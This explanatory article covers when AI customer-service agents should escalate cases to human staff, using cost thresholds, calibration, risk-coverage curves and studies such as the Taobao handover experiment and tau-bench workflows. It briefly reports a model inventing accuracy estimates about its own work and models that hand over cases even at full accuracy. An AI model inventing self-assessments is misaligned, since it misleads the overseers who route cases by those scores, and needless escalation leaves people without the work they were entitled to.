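*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that only this threshold minimises the expected cost, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

Suppose a wrong closing costs $60 and a person's time costs $6 per case, so the threshold is 90%. Agents A and B from the opening example each close 1,000 cases and get 800 right.

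- Agent A's raw score is 95% on every case, so the company hands over nothing. The 200 failures cost it $12,000.
- Agent A's recalibrated score is 80% on every case, so the company hands over all 1,000, which costs $6,000.
- Agent B scores 300 cases at 45%, and handing them over costs $1,800. It keeps the 700 cases scored at 95%, of which 35 fail and cost $2,100. The total is $3,900.

Recalibration halves agent A's cost to $6,000, but only because it shows that the company shouldn't use the agent for these cases. The company would pay the same amount with no agent. Agent B saves another $2,100 because its scores separate the cases.

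Agent B's AUROC of 0.83 is well above GPT-5.5's 0.72 on the airline tasks. If 80% of cases succeed and the scores of successful and failed cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.72 lowers the cost only to about $5,500, and the company would have to hand about 76% of its cases to people to get there.

### When the stakes change or staff make mistakes

The threshold rises with the loss from a wrong closing. The next table keeps the cost of a person at $6.

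| Loss from a wrong closing | Threshold | Agent A, raw | Agent A, recalibrated | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $20 | 70% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| $60 | 90% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $3,900 |
| $200 | 97% | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Agent B's better ranking makes no difference at either end of the table, because the agent should keep every case when mistakes are cheap and staff should handle every case when mistakes are very expensive. A company could therefore set a separate threshold for each case, based on the amount of the refund or booking. It can estimate the cost of human review by multiplying review time by hourly pay, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does for content moderation.

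The rule also assumes that a handover prevents the whole loss. If the score is calculated at the end of a case, the agent has already made the refund or cancelled the booking, so a handover helps only as far as a person can undo those actions.

Staff make mistakes too. If a person handles a case correctly with probability $h$, a handover costs $H + (1-h)L$, and the threshold becomes

$$p < h - \frac{H}{L}$$

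In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same formula for a weak model that can pass its work to a stronger one. If staff are right 95% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 90% to 85%, and agent B's total cost rises to $4,800. If they are right only 90% of the time, handing over all of agent A's cases costs $12,000, the same as handing over none.

Measuring $h$ is difficult. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that staff don't receive a random selection of cases, so their success rate may change with the threshold. Staff who are right 95% of the time on ordinary cases may do worse on the ones the agent finds hardest.

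A field experiment at the Chinese shopping site Taobao suggests that staff also leave some cases unresolved. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 support chats from August 2024, most of which staff handled without an AI agent. In 43% of the chats, the customer got in touch again about the same issue within seven days. Some of these customers may only have wanted an update, but probably not all of them.

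The experiment also shows that the timing of a handover matters. Staff supervised the agent in 11,069 chats and took over about two thirds of them. Wang and colleagues compared these chats with similar ones that staff handled from the start.

| Reason for the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
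| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| A supervisor decided to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Handovers prompted by frustration tended to come late in the chat, and staff then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Waiting for a customer to get angry therefore seems to raise $H$ and lower $h$. This evidence is weaker than the randomized design suggests, because the experiment randomly assigned staff but not the reasons for handovers. Frustrated customers may also have had harder problems.

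### Error rates among the cases an agent keeps

A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the agent keeps fewer cases. Coverage, $c$, is the share of cases it keeps, starting with those that have the highest scores. Risk, $r(c)$, is the error rate among the cases it keeps. If the score is useful, risk falls as coverage falls.

| Share of cases the agent keeps | Agent A's error rate | Agent B's error rate | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
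|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 85% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| 70% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |

Agent A's curve is flat because all its scores are the same. Agent B's stops falling at 70% because the remaining 700 cases are tied at 95%.

If staff make no mistakes, the average cost per case at any point on the curve is

$$c\,r(c)\,L + (1-c)\,H$$

For agent B at 70% coverage, this is 0.7 × 0.05 × $60 + 0.3 × $6 = $3.90, as before.

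Two agents with nearly the same success rate may have to hand different shares of their cases to people to reach the same reliability. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 cases from a clinical audit, in which an agent reads a patient's records to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. If cases were selected by the agent's stated confidence, clinicians would have to take 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's for agent and clinicians together to reach a reliability of 76%.

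These review rates seem high for such a small improvement, since perfect reviewers could raise either agent to 76% by checking about one case in eight at random. But the method requires a margin for sampling error on cases not used to choose the threshold, and it depends on an assumption about how often clinicians are right. A different margin or assumption would change the review rates, so the gap between the two agents is more informative than the rates.

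Tayebati and colleagues measured average accuracy on service conversations in τ²-bench as they set aside more and more of the uncertain cases. Average accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.73, depending on the agent and domain, when they used TRACER, their score based on the worst moments of a conversation. It was between 0.24 and 0.65 when they used the agents' stated confidence, and TRACER was better in all nine tests.

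These averages depend on how often the agent succeeds as well as how well the score ranks its cases. TRACER ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash's telecom cases better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's retail cases (AUROC 0.81 against 0.67), but average accuracy was much lower on the telecom cases (0.52 against 0.73). A company comparing scores should therefore test them on the same agent's cases.

Stated confidence can also leave the curve almost flat, as it did for most of the airline agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

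### Letting the agent decide when to ask for help

Models differ widely in how readily they hand cases over when a company leaves the decision to them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking. The prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases.

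The accuracy threshold for going ahead was about 54% for GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-9B, so both usually went ahead even when they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. For GPT-5 nano it was 91%. Two other models would have handed over more than half of their cases even at 100% accuracy. Neither the size of a model nor its maker predicted its threshold.

Telling a model how much worse a mistake is than a handover helped only some of the time. When a mistake was four times as bad, the model should have handed over any case it had less than a 75% chance of getting right. Telling Qwen3.5-9B this ratio raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. GPT-5 mini went from 65% to 87% with both.

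Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised its share of correct decisions to almost 100%, but the prompt still supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made up accuracy estimates, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own work. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic just as well, and a company can then change the threshold without retraining anything.

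### Rechecking difficult requests before acting

Some doubtful cases may not need a person. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) tested a system that sends difficult requests to a stricter workflow run by the same agent.

After each customer message, the agent's model labels the conversation "simple" or "complex". A conversation is complex if the customer's requests can interfere with one another, such as changes to two orders or "exchange it if you have my size, otherwise refund me". Once labeled complex, a conversation stays in the stricter workflow, where the agent looks for conflicts to clear up with the customer. Before every change to the records, the model also rechecks the proposed tool call, checking that the details are exactly right and that the change wouldn't block something else the customer wants. The agent can then make the change, correct it,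 ask the customer or stop.

Chen and colleagues ran 114 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench four times each, with and without the system, and counted a task as passed if at least three runs succeeded. They had a language model read the ordinary runs beforehand to identify tasks with conflicting demands. The figures below for the other tasks are the totals minus the figures for the tasks with conflicting demands.

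| Agent (simulated customer) | Retail, conflicting demands (61 tasks) | Retail, other (53) | Airline, conflicting demands (20) | Airline, other (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 | 9 → 13 | 25 → 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 | 11 → 13 | 26 → 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 3.5) | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 | – | – |

The system improved results on conflicting requests in all five comparisons. In one airline task, the customer wanted to remove a checked bag, which the policy forbids, and switch to a nonstop flight, which it allows. The ordinary agent explained the bag rule and never changed the flight, even after the customer confirmed. The stricter workflow separated the two requests and changed the flight.

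However, ChatGPT 5.5 passed 12 fewer of the other retail tasks with the system than without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine tasks dilute the benefit, but that can't explain a loss this large. They report that every retail task sent to the stricter workflow had conflicting demands, so the workflow shouldn't have affected the others. Until someone explains the drop, a company should test a system like this on its routine requests too.

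The gains are also uncertain. In the first retail comparison, only 29 of the 244 runs with conflicting demands entered the stricter workflow, so some of the improvement from 37 to 45 may be due to chance.

The extra checking takes time. In eight retail tasks that went from failing to passing, the average number of tool calls rose from 4.6 to 9.5 and the average conversation from 36 to 74 seconds. Customers wrote only slightly more messages, 7.0 on average, up from 6.3. These tasks were all successes, so they don't show how many tool calls or how much time the stricter workflow adds when it doesn't help.

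### A vendor's test of trust scores

Cleanlab sells software that scores how trustworthy a language model's output is. Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, report the company's own test of it on τ²-bench. The software scored every message and tool call before the agent sent it, and Cleanlab tried two responses to a low score:

- **Handover:** the whole case goes to a person as soon as any output scores below the threshold.
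- **Rewrite:** the agent tries again after seeing its first attempt and the reason for the low score. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

Cleanlab reports that these responses cut failure rates by up to 50%. The main test used GPT-5 for the agent and the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini for scoring.

A rewrite can catch a mistake before it reaches the records. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange an item for a wool overcoat or a peacoat, but the agent was about to look up a fleece jacket. After a low score, it instead told the customer that there were no coats and offered the fleece. The scorer could spot this mistake because the customer had said what they wanted.

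"Up to 50%" is the best result from a company with a product to sell, so a buyer should expect less. The handover result is the failure rate among only the cases the agent kept, so handing over most cases can make it look excellent while saving little staff time.

The handover rule may also work partly by detecting long conversations, because a case with 40 outputs has more chances to fall below the threshold than a case with 10.

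### How people respond to a confidence score

Staff who take over a case may see the agent's confidence, which can affect their judgment. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. They believed the advice came from an AI system, but the researchers had scripted it to be right exactly half the time.

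Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence matched the quality of the advice, but by only 2 points when it didn't. Participants were more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice if the advice came with high confidence (odds ratio 0.46, versus 0.14 for low confidence). Low confidence also led people to reject good advice.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching scores "well-calibrated", meaning that confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. This is closer to perfect discrimination than to calibration. Agent A's recalibrated scores are calibrated too, but scores like those wouldn't have helped these participants.

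The effect may be a different size for support staff, who can look up an order instead of relying on what the agent says. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty could have affected the results. Still, a reviewer who sees "95% confident" beside a refund may well check it less carefully. A company can avoid this risk by using the score to choose cases for review and hiding it from the reviewer.

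### Checks that work without a score

Several other checks don't depend on the agent recognising its own mistakes.

| Check | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover of low-scored cases | Those that lower the score | Confident mistakes | Staff time |
| Reading the record back | Missing or failed actions | A valid change to the wrong item | One more tool call |
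| Asking the customer to confirm | A misunderstood request | A refund that fails afterwards, or a policy the agent misstates | An extra message |
| Review of a random sample | Any that a reviewer with the records and policy can see | Mistakes in cases outside the sample | Staff time |

Reading the record back costs so little that it is worth doing even if it catches few failures. Suppose 20% of cases fail, the read-back finds a tenth of these failures, and a person fixes each one for $6, while a missed failure costs $60. The check then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.1 × ($60 − $6) = $1.08 per case, probably far more than a tool call costs. A company should therefore add this check before it pays for repeated runs or a complex score.

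Asking the customer works best before the agent changes anything, and only if the question is specific. "Shall I refund the black headphones from your May order to your Visa card?" gives the customer a chance to spot the wrong item, unlike a general "Shall I go ahead?" Even specific questions won't catch every mistake, since the τ-bench policies already require the agent to get the customer's agreement, and agents still fail tasks in that benchmark.

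Asking the customer a question at the end of the case is much less useful. Many customers won't respond (they rated only 17% of the Taobao chats), and those who believe a false answer from the agent will confirm it.

Support teams can also combine these checks with a score. Software can read back every change, and staff can then review the cases that still look doubtful. Advani's word-based classifier could help choose those cases, since about half of the conversations it flagged were false successes when it flagged 10% for review. With the costs in the example, reviewing a case with a 50% chance of failure costs $6 and avoids an expected loss of $30.

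### What high scores can hide

A company that reviews only low-scored cases never learns how often its high-scored cases fail. With agent B, staff would review the 300 cases scored at 45% but miss all 35 failures among the other 700.

This is particularly risky after a change to the model or the policy. Suppose the failure rate among agent B's high-scored cases rises from 5% to 15%. The loss on them rises from $2,100 to $6,300, which is more than the $4,200 it would cost to hand them over, so the company should now hand them over too. But the 300 cases that staff review may look the same as before, so the company may not notice the rise in failures.

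Reviewing a random 100 of the 700 high-scored cases would probably reveal the problem. Reviewers would find about 5 failures at the old failure rate and about 15 at the new one. The 95% intervals for the true rate would be roughly 2–11% and 9–23%. Detecting a smaller rise would require a larger sample or several rounds of review.

At the old failure rate, this review costs $600 and finds about five failures. If staff can still prevent the full loss, that saves $300, so the company pays a net $300 to learn whether its high scores are still reliable and to collect outcomes for recalibrating them. Under the handover rule alone, staff would never review these cases, because each review costs $6 and saves only $3 on average.
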